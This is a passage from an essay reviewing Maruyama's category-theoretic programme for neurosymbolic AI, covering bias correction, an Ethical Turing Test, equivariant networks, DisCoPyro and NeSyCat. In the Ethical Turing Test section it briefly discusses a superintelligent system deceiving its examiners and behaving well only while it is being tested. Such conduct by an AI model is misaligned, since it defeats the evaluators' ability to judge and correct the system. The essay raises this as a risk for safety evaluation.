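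Category theory has a larger role here than in the Lean proofs. Ammann calls "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" the programme's bet for describing software, circuits and physical processes in a common language. This tests part of Maruyama's hope on a large scale, though the categories mainly connect descriptions of systems rather than connecting a learned component with a symbolic one. Ammann also notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

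### Explanations and causes

Explainability and causality are among Maruyama's five features, but he says little about how to achieve either. In the 2021 paper, he writes that string diagrams make a design transparent. The diagrams show a system's parts and how they connect, but if one part is a neural network with a billion weights, they don't explain what happens inside it.

Some symbolic systems have a definite mechanism for explaining their answers. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, describe a reasoning program called s(CASP), which works backwards from a question. Suppose it has the rules "a bird flies unless it is abnormal" and "penguins are abnormal". Asked whether Tweety flies, it finds that Tweety is a bird, looks for a reason to call Tweety abnormal, finds none and answers yes.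 For a penguin, it finds the exception and answers no. The record of these steps, called the proof trace, is the explanation, and the program can translate it into ordinary language. A language model can also give reasons for its answer, but Tudor and colleagues point out that it may invent them or give reasons that belong to a different answer.

A proof trace has limits too. In some of the applications that Tudor and colleagues describe, a language model first translates the user's words into logical statements. If it mistranslates the question, the trace correctly shows how the system answered a different question. The trace also starts from the rules, so it gives no reason to believe them.

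To reason about causes, a system needs a model of what happens when somebody intervenes, as well as rules. "If the barometer falls, a storm is coming" is a good rule for prediction, but pushing the needle down does not bring a storm. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes work on this problem that is close to category theory. At a meeting of category theorists and AI safety researchers in May 2021, a few months before Maruyama presented his paper, Scott Garrabrant showed how to break a set of possibilities into factors and, for certain patterns in statistical data, prove that a causal relationship exists.

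### Correcting learned bias

Maruyama's argument about bias starts from a 2017 paper in *Science* by Caliskan and colleagues, who found human-like biases in word meanings learned from ordinary text. In the 2020 paper, Maruyama compares machine learning to a very obedient child who copies bad behaviour along with good. If the data are biased, a better learner reproduces the bias more accurately, so a worse learner may be fairer. Maruyama concludes that a purely statistical system may have no way to protect itself from bias, and that norms have to come from elsewhere.

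Maruyama proposes to correct learned biases with explicit ethical rules, which would connect to the language model through a categorical structure that both share. He doesn't work out an example, but here is a simple one. Suppose each word has two coordinates, and the first records an association with men (positive) or women (negative). "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "engineer" is (0.5, 0.3). The rule "names of jobs have no gender" becomes a map that sets the first coordinate to 0, giving (0, 0.8) and (0, 0.3). This map is an arrow in the category of vector spaces, so it composes with the rest of the language model.

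The category theory in this example guarantees that the correction fits into the larger calculation, but it doesn't identify which coordinate represents gender. In a real network, a concept is usually spread over many coordinates that also carry other information. If the second coordinate partly reflects how many women do a job, the correction leaves that information in place, and a later step can use it to reconstruct the bias. A rule about gender therefore needs a reliable way to find where the network represents gender, which is the pedestrian problem again.

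Somebody also has to choose the rules, because a symbolic system can enforce a rule exactly but can't determine which rule is fair. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people in one group and 40 in the other would repay. A perfect predictor approves 60 and 40. If the rule is to approve equal numbers, say 50 from each group, the bank has to turn down 10 people who would repay and lend to 10 who would not. If the rule is to treat people alike when they are equally likely to repay, the bank has to keep the unequal numbers.

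People who write rules have their own biases. Tudor and colleagues mention this risk when discussing Cyc, a project that has spent four decades writing down common-sense knowledge by hand. Ammann treats the choice of specifications as an open problem for the social sciences, and wants the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable.

Developers can also train a statistical system on norms, so the claim that such a system has no means of avoiding bias is too strong. Anthropic does this with *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026. Most of the document explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it also includes firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The norms come from outside the ordinary training text, as Maruyama says they must, but the model learns them in training and needs no separate symbolic component to apply them.

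However, training models to follow human values doesn't reliably remove bias. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models trained this way. The models had to match words with names or groups, for instance choosing a man's or a woman's name to go with "office" or "home". They reproduced common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, though they appeared unbiased on more direct tests. All eight are older than today's leading models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

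The result supports Maruyama's worry about learned bias, but it also makes his remedy look harder to apply. Matching one woman's name with "home" is not wrong in itself. The bias is in the pattern across many answers, so a rule that checks answers one at a time would miss it. A rule about the whole pattern could detect it, but would need statistics. Maruyama reports no test of his remedy, so its results can't be compared with those of training.

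### The Ethical Turing Test and hard-coded rules

Maruyama proposes an Ethical Turing Test to find out whether an AI system is ethical. The examiners try to mislead the system with biased data or bad reasoning, and it passes if it still judges correctly. They might show it the records of a firm that rejected nearly all its female applicants, then ask it to rank new candidates. Maruyama thinks this could be harder than the original Turing Test, because correcting a mistake is often harder than giving a right answer. He says he knows this from marking the work of hundreds of logic students. *Moral Philosophy of Artificial General Intelligence*, another of his papers from the AGI 2021 conference, extends the test from judgements to deeds.

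Maruyama admits that a highly unethical system could pass the test. A superintelligent one could see through the examiners' tricks and deceive them in turn, hiding its real nature. He replies that people can do the same and that no test of human character is conclusive either. This is true but not very reassuring. Society copes with dishonest people partly because each has limited power and others can stop them, and both conditions may fail for a superintelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the same difficulty more practically. They want proofs about a system's behaviour in place of test results, because a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

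Maruyama also suggests a safeguard that does not depend on the system's character. Developers could hard-code a minimum set of safety constraints that the AI must always follow. This is feasible when a program can measure or control what the constraint covers. For example, a program can limit a robot arm's speed, and an operating system can block an AI agent from deleting certain files, whatever the agent has learned. *Claude's new constitution* also contains firm rules, but the model learns them in training, which makes them less secure. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) criticises methods of this type as vulnerable to inputs designed to defeat them. It instead uses machine-checked proofs to govern the workflow in which a model operates, and uses category theory in one of those proofs.

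A rule such as "never seriously harm a person" is much more difficult to hard-code than a speed limit, because a program would first have to recognise people and predict harm. Training can give a model a working grasp of these concepts but cannot guarantee that it will act on them. For the extreme harms that worry Maruyama most, the practical option is to hard-code limits on a system's access to things such as weapons, money or other computers, and to accept that these limits will also block some harmless uses.

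## Learning systems built on category theory

Maruyama's papers from 2019 to 2021 used other people's systems as their main evidence for categorical AI. He and his co-authors have since built their own learning systems, whose scores can be compared with those of other methods.

### From drawing networks to searching for them

The string diagrams that Maruyama recommended for language can also record the design of a neural network once someone has chosen it. Each layer is a box and each wire carries a vector. Many networks, for example, add a layer's input to its output, giving x + f(x). In the diagram, the wire for x splits in two, one branch passes through the box f, and both branches end at a box for addition. Tom Xu and Maruyama worked on such diagrams in 2021, and again with Vincent Abbott in 2024.

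*Computing with Categories in Machine Learning* (Sennesh, Xu and Maruyama, 2023) describes DisCoPyro, a system that selects a diagram by searching over ways to compose program parts, and trains the parts at the same time. It builds on Pyro, a language for probabilistic programs, and on DisCoPy, a Python toolbox for computing with string diagrams that de Felice, Toumi and Coecke introduced in *DisCoPy* (2020). A first version of DisCoPyro appeared with *Learning a Deep Generative Model like a Program* (2020).

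The user supplies a list of building blocks, which are small neural networks with fixed input and output types. One block might turn 2 numbers into 196, and another might turn 196 numbers into the 784 pixels of a small image. Two blocks compose only if the output type of one is the input type of the other, so the parts of any program the system builds will fit together. DisCoPyro treats the types as points and the blocks as arrows between them, then takes a random walk from the starting type to the target type. It favours blocks that lead towards the target, using this distance:

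d(i, j) = −log [e^A]ᵢⱼ

The matrix A has a 1 wherever a block leads from type i to type j. Its exponential sums the number of routes of each length n, divided by n!, so a target is close if many short routes lead to it. At the basic setting, the chance of choosing a block is proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance remaining afterwards. If one block leaves a distance of 0.5 and another leaves 2, the system picks the first about 82% of the time. Some steps split into parallel branches, and each branch gets its own search. Sennesh and colleagues describe this nesting with an operad, a relative of a category in which an arrow can have several inputs.

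The finished program is a decoder, which turns random numbers into an image. To learn from real images, the system also has to work backwards from an image to the numbers that might have produced it. Each block therefore has a partner network that runs the other way, and reversing the whole diagram gives an encoder. Training raises the left-hand side of this inequality:

E_q[log p(x, z, f) − log q(z, f | x)] ≤ log p(x)

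Here x is the image, z the random numbers, f the program and q the system's estimate of z and f. The right-hand side measures how well the model accounts for the image. Nobody can compute it directly, so the system raises the lower bound instead, adjusting the blocks, the encoder and the preferences among programs together.

Sennesh and colleagues tested DisCoPyro on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters designed for research on learning from few examples. The score is the average of log p(x) per pixel on characters kept for evaluation, and higher is better:

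| Model | Learns its structure | Image size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph VAE | Yes | 28 × 28 | −0.1334 |
| Sequential Attention | No | 28 × 28 | −0.1218 |
| Variational Homoencoder | No | 28 × 28 | −0.0780 |
| Generative Neurosymbolic | Yes | 105 × 105 | −0.0348 |
| DisCoPyro | Yes | 28 × 28 | −0.0148 |

DisCoPyro came first, but the comparison is weak. The runner-up worked on images with 14 times as many pixels, and the researchers had no standard deviations for the other models. DisCoPyro's score is also comparable only with other densities, because it uses a Gaussian density, which can exceed 1, unlike the probability that a pixel is black or white. Its score over 784 pixels is −11.6. As a probability, that would be about 1 in 110,000 for one exact drawing of a character, which is far too high given how many ways there are to draw one. Sennesh and colleagues do not say how the other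 models score their pixels. They also did not test the same blocks in a fixed arrangement, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

The search produces a diagram that people can read. In one example, the program generates a patch of the image, expands it into a full canvas, then generates a second patch and inserts it. The diagram shows the order of operations, but each box is still a neural network with learned weights.

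### Networks that respect a chosen structure

Maruyama's more recent work concerns equivariance. A model is equivariant if transforming the input and then applying the model gives the same result as applying the model and then transforming the output. For example, if a network outlines the cat in a photo, moving the photo three pixels to the right should move the outline by three pixels too. Researchers had already built networks that are equivariant under groups of transformations, such as shifts and rotations, which can always be undone. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2025) extends the idea to categories, whose arrows can also represent transformations that lose information, such as merging the signals from a person's left and right arms into one.

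Suppose a and b are two forms that the data can take, and u is an arrow from b to a. By convention, the data move against the arrow. X(u) turns inputs of form a into inputs of form b, and Y(u) does the same for outputs. The network has one part for each form, F_a and F_b, and they must satisfy:

Y(u)∘F_a = F_b∘X(u)

Suppose form a is a pair of numbers, form b is a single number, and X(u) and Y(u) both keep the first number and drop the second. Let F_a(x₁, x₂) = (2x₁, 5x₂). Applying F_a to (3, 4) gives (6, 20), and dropping the second number leaves 6. Dropping the second number first leaves 3, so F_b must turn 3 into 6 to match. The same holds for every input, so F_b must double its input.

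The condition also rules out some choices of F_a. For example, if F_a(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, 5x₂), no F_b can satisfy it, because the first output depends on x₂, which is not an input to F_b.

In a linear layer, such conditions force some weights to be equal or zero. Suppose five sensors stand in a ring and each sends one number. An unrestricted layer that maps these five numbers to five outputs, one per position in the ring, has 25 weights. If rotating the ring must rotate the output in the same way, each weight depends only on the offset between its input and output positions, which reduces the number of independent weights to 5. If reflecting the ring must also reflect the output, offsets of the same size to the left and right share a weight, which reduces the number to 3.

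Maruyama's universal approximation theorem addresses the worry that such restrictions might make a network too weak to be useful. It shows that, under some technical conditions, category-equivariant networks can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the equivariance condition, as closely as one likes, over any compact (roughly, closed and bounded) set of inputs. The theorem does not give the size of the network needed or guarantee that training will find it.

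In *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Maruyama develops a related family, order-equivariant networks. They work on data arranged in a partial order, in which some items rank below others. A graph can be treated as a partial order by placing each point below the lines that end at it. When the items are relabelled in a way that preserves the order, the outputs must be relabelled in the same way. The framework covers graph neural networks and sheaf neural networks, which also specify how to translate data between neighbouring parts.

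Maruyama proves that message-passing networks can approximate every equivariant function if each site keeps a separate record for every source and the number of layers is at least the greatest distance between two sites. Ordinary message-passing networks cannot do this, because each site combines its neighbours' messages and does not record where they began. Fewer layers are not enough either. In a chain of five sites, a value of 0 or 1 at one end cannot affect the other end within three layers. A three-layer network meant to copy that value across therefore gives the same output in both cases, and is wrong by at least ½ in one of them. The separate records take a lot of memory, since their number grows with the square of the number of sites.

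### Tests on movement data

Most of the companion experiments concern recognising activities from motion sensors. The UCI-HAR dataset contains smartphone accelerometer and gyroscope recordings, each 128 time steps long, of six activities. Maruyama distorted the test recordings by shifting them in time, changing the strength of each sensor's signal and rotating the axes at random.

In *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition*, Maruyama (2025) removed these distortions with hand-designed features. Rotation changes the readings on the three axes but not their combined size, √(x² + y² + z²), so (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both become 5. Dividing by the overall strength of the signal removes changes of scale, and keeping only the size of each frequency component removes time shifts. A linear classifier then got 64% of the distorted recordings right, compared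 with 18% on the raw readings and about 17% for guessing. A version that did not account for rotation reached 44%, and one that did not account for changes in signal strength reached 59%.

In *Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition*, Maruyama (2025) built similar properties into a neural network called CatEquiv. Its accuracy was 73%, compared with 44% for a convolutional network that treats each recording as a loop and 17.5% for the same network with zeros added at both ends. The last result is suspiciously low, since the two comparison networks differ only in how they treat the ends of a recording. The same change lowered CatEquiv's F1 score of 0.73, a combined measure of precision and recall, by only 0.10, so the plain network was probably a poor baseline.

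CatEquiv's invariance to rotation makes postures harder to recognize. Its F1 score was 0.97 for walking but only 0.36 for sitting and 0.56 for lying down. The direction of gravity relative to the phone helps to distinguish postures, and a network that ignores all rotations discards this information.

The largest gap comes from CatHAR, a benchmark Maruyama and Yasuda built in 2026. It has 1,080 recordings of 18 people doing six activities with sensors on the torso, arms and legs. The axes were rotated differently for each sensor and each person. The researchers trained the models on 12 people, validated them on 3 and tested them on the remaining 3. Averaged over five runs, their equivariant network was 97.8% accurate, compared with 63.3% for a transformer and 49.3% for a network that combines convolution with an LSTM.

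Much of this advantage comes from the known rotations between sensors, which the equivariant network uses to align their signals. It then passes features computed from the aligned signals to a transformer. The other two models get unaligned signals and do not use the rotations. The researchers also designed the benchmark so that three of the activities differ only in how the arms and legs move relative to each other. A transformer with aligned signals would have been a fairer comparison.

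The network also guarantees consistent predictions when someone merges the left and right sensors. Merging cannot be undone, so it requires the new part of the theory. But the reported accuracies are for all five sensors kept separate, so they mainly test how the models handle rotation, which the older theory of groups already covers.

### What the guarantee adds to trust

An equivariant network gives a form of verification. If its layers ignore rotation by construction, rotating a recording cannot change the network's answer, apart from rounding errors. Testing could not establish this, because it could never cover every rotation. The guarantee also avoids a difficulty with the self-driving car, where nobody could write a formula for "the image shows a pedestrian", because rotation has an exact formula and the guarantee holds whatever the recording shows.

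A network can satisfy equivariance and still get most of its outputs wrong, because equivariance concerns how outputs for different inputs relate to each other. For example, a network that labels every recording "walking" is completely unaffected by rotation. Somebody also has to choose the right transformations, which is another case of needing a good specification. CatEquiv has trouble with postures because its equivariance guarantee works as designed.

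The same technique could enforce a simple fairness rule. Suppose a loan model f gives an applicant a score of 0.6 if the form says "man" and 0.4 if it says "woman", with everything else unchanged. Averaging the two scores gives 0.5 in both cases, so the recorded gender no longer affects the score. Maruyama's order-equivariant networks use averages of this kind to enforce their symmetries. The rule would hold for every possible form, which training cannot guarantee. As with the corrected word vectors, the model could still infer gender from other details, such as a first name.

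Other researchers have tried to build the laws of logic into neural networks. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) uses category theory for this purpose. Such a network could, for instance, always give "p and q" the same value as "q and p". This is closer to the verifiable reasoning Maruyama promised in 2021, but it has a similar limit, because a network can combine p and q correctly and still be wrong about whether p is true.

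Maruyama has not used his equivariant networks to test the ethical rules or the correction of learned bias that he proposed in 2021. He writes in the ICML paper's impact statement that the theory seems to have no societal consequences that need highlighting.

### Several logics in one framework

NeSyCat, a project by another group at the University of Osnabrück, comes closest to Maruyama's original plan. Neurosymbolic systems use different logics. Some treat statements as true or false, some give them degrees of truth, and others give them probabilities, so rules written for one system often do not work in another. NeSyCat gives these logics a common definition of truth that leaves open the truth values, the operations that combine them, and the choice of monad. In category theory, a monad specifies what kind of result a computation gives, such as a single value or a probability distribution,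 and how to chain computations of that kind.

Schellhorn, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2026), in *NeSyCat Torch*, added neural networks to the framework and tested it on MNIST addition. In this task, a system receives two images of handwritten digits, and the only label it trains on is their sum. The rule is n = digit(x) + digit(y), where "digit" is a neural network. Suppose the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being a 5, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 3. The probability that the sum is 8 is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the true sum is 8, training adjusts the network to raise this probability. The network learned to read about 97% of digits correctly without labels for individual digits.

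This is a working example of what Maruyama hoped functors could do for AI. A functor turns ordinary addition, a symbolic rule, into an operation on the network's numerical outputs. The programmer writes the rule once, and the system interprets it one way for training and another for evaluation.

Using the same neural network and training schedule as each competing system, NeSyCat Torch got 94.6% of sums right against 93.5% for Logic Tensor Networks, and 94.2% against 92.2% for DeepProbLog. On sums of two four-digit numbers it reached 92.0%, slightly behind DeepStochLog at 92.7%, while Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog ran out of time. Schellhorn and colleagues note that their system and DeepProbLog maximise the same probability. The speedup therefore comes from skipping unneeded branches of the calculation. The experiment covers only the probabilistic reading of the logic, so it does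 not test the framework's main attraction, its ability to handle several logics.

Since 2019, Maruyama has proposed using category theory to join symbolic and statistical AI, and in 2023 Sennesh and colleagues compared DisCoPyro with other neurosymbolic models. Schellhorn notes in *NeSyCat Theory* that NeSyCat's semantics is closely related to the 2010 language model by Coecke and colleagues, which was Maruyama's main example. Schellhorn's statement that category theory had not been "applied directly to neuro-symbolic AI" is therefore too strong as a historical claim. It is easier to defend if "directly" means giving a categorical semantics to existing neurosymbolic logics and running it. Maruyama's early papers proposed a direction for such work but did not carry it out.

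### Is category theory only a new name?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object that category theory has merely renamed known methods. CatEquiv consists of standard tools such as convolutions, normalisation, averages and magnitudes. Maruyama describes the hand-designed features as grounded in classical signal processing. He explains in an appendix that even the order-equivariant networks get their symmetry from a group that acts on the partial order. The order only helps to determine which sites communicate.

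A common categorical description lets people prove a theorem once for many kinds of network. Maruyama's approximation theorem for order-equivariant networks applies to both graph and sheaf networks, and he states that it is new even for sheaf networks alone. If so, the description does more than rename existing networks. The theory can also give exact design rules. For the phone sensors, Maruyama proves that a linear layer respects the sensor hierarchy if and only if it never mixes the accelerometer's signal with the gyroscope's. An engineer might have kept the signals separate anyway, but the proof shows that the separation is necessary.

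Some experimental evidence also comes from outside Maruyama's group. A survey, *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), describes a method that learns functors to translate between datasets without matched examples. It reports that the method learned markedly more efficiently than conventional sequence-to-sequence models. This suggests that categorical methods can help in practice, but an engineer could write the same training objective without mentioning functors.

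The objection is therefore much stronger against the experiments than against the theorems. In CatEquiv, removing the magnitudes lowered the F1 score by 0.22, and letting each axis have its own filters lowered it by 0.18, so the magnitudes and the shared filters both matter. But the experiment does not show that anyone needed category theory to choose them. A better test would compare a design derived from a category with the best design engineers could build from the same knowledge of the sensors.

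Other researchers have taken up the software more visibly than the wider programme. A later paper on the toolbox, *DisCoPy* (2023), mentions DisCoPyro as an application. The survey *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* (2024) also discusses DisCoPyro and credits this kind of work with making Bayesian models more efficient, although the Omniglot experiment did not measure efficiency. *NeSyCat Torch* has much the same goal as Maruyama's programme and cites other work on categorical deep learning, but it cites none of Maruyama's papers.
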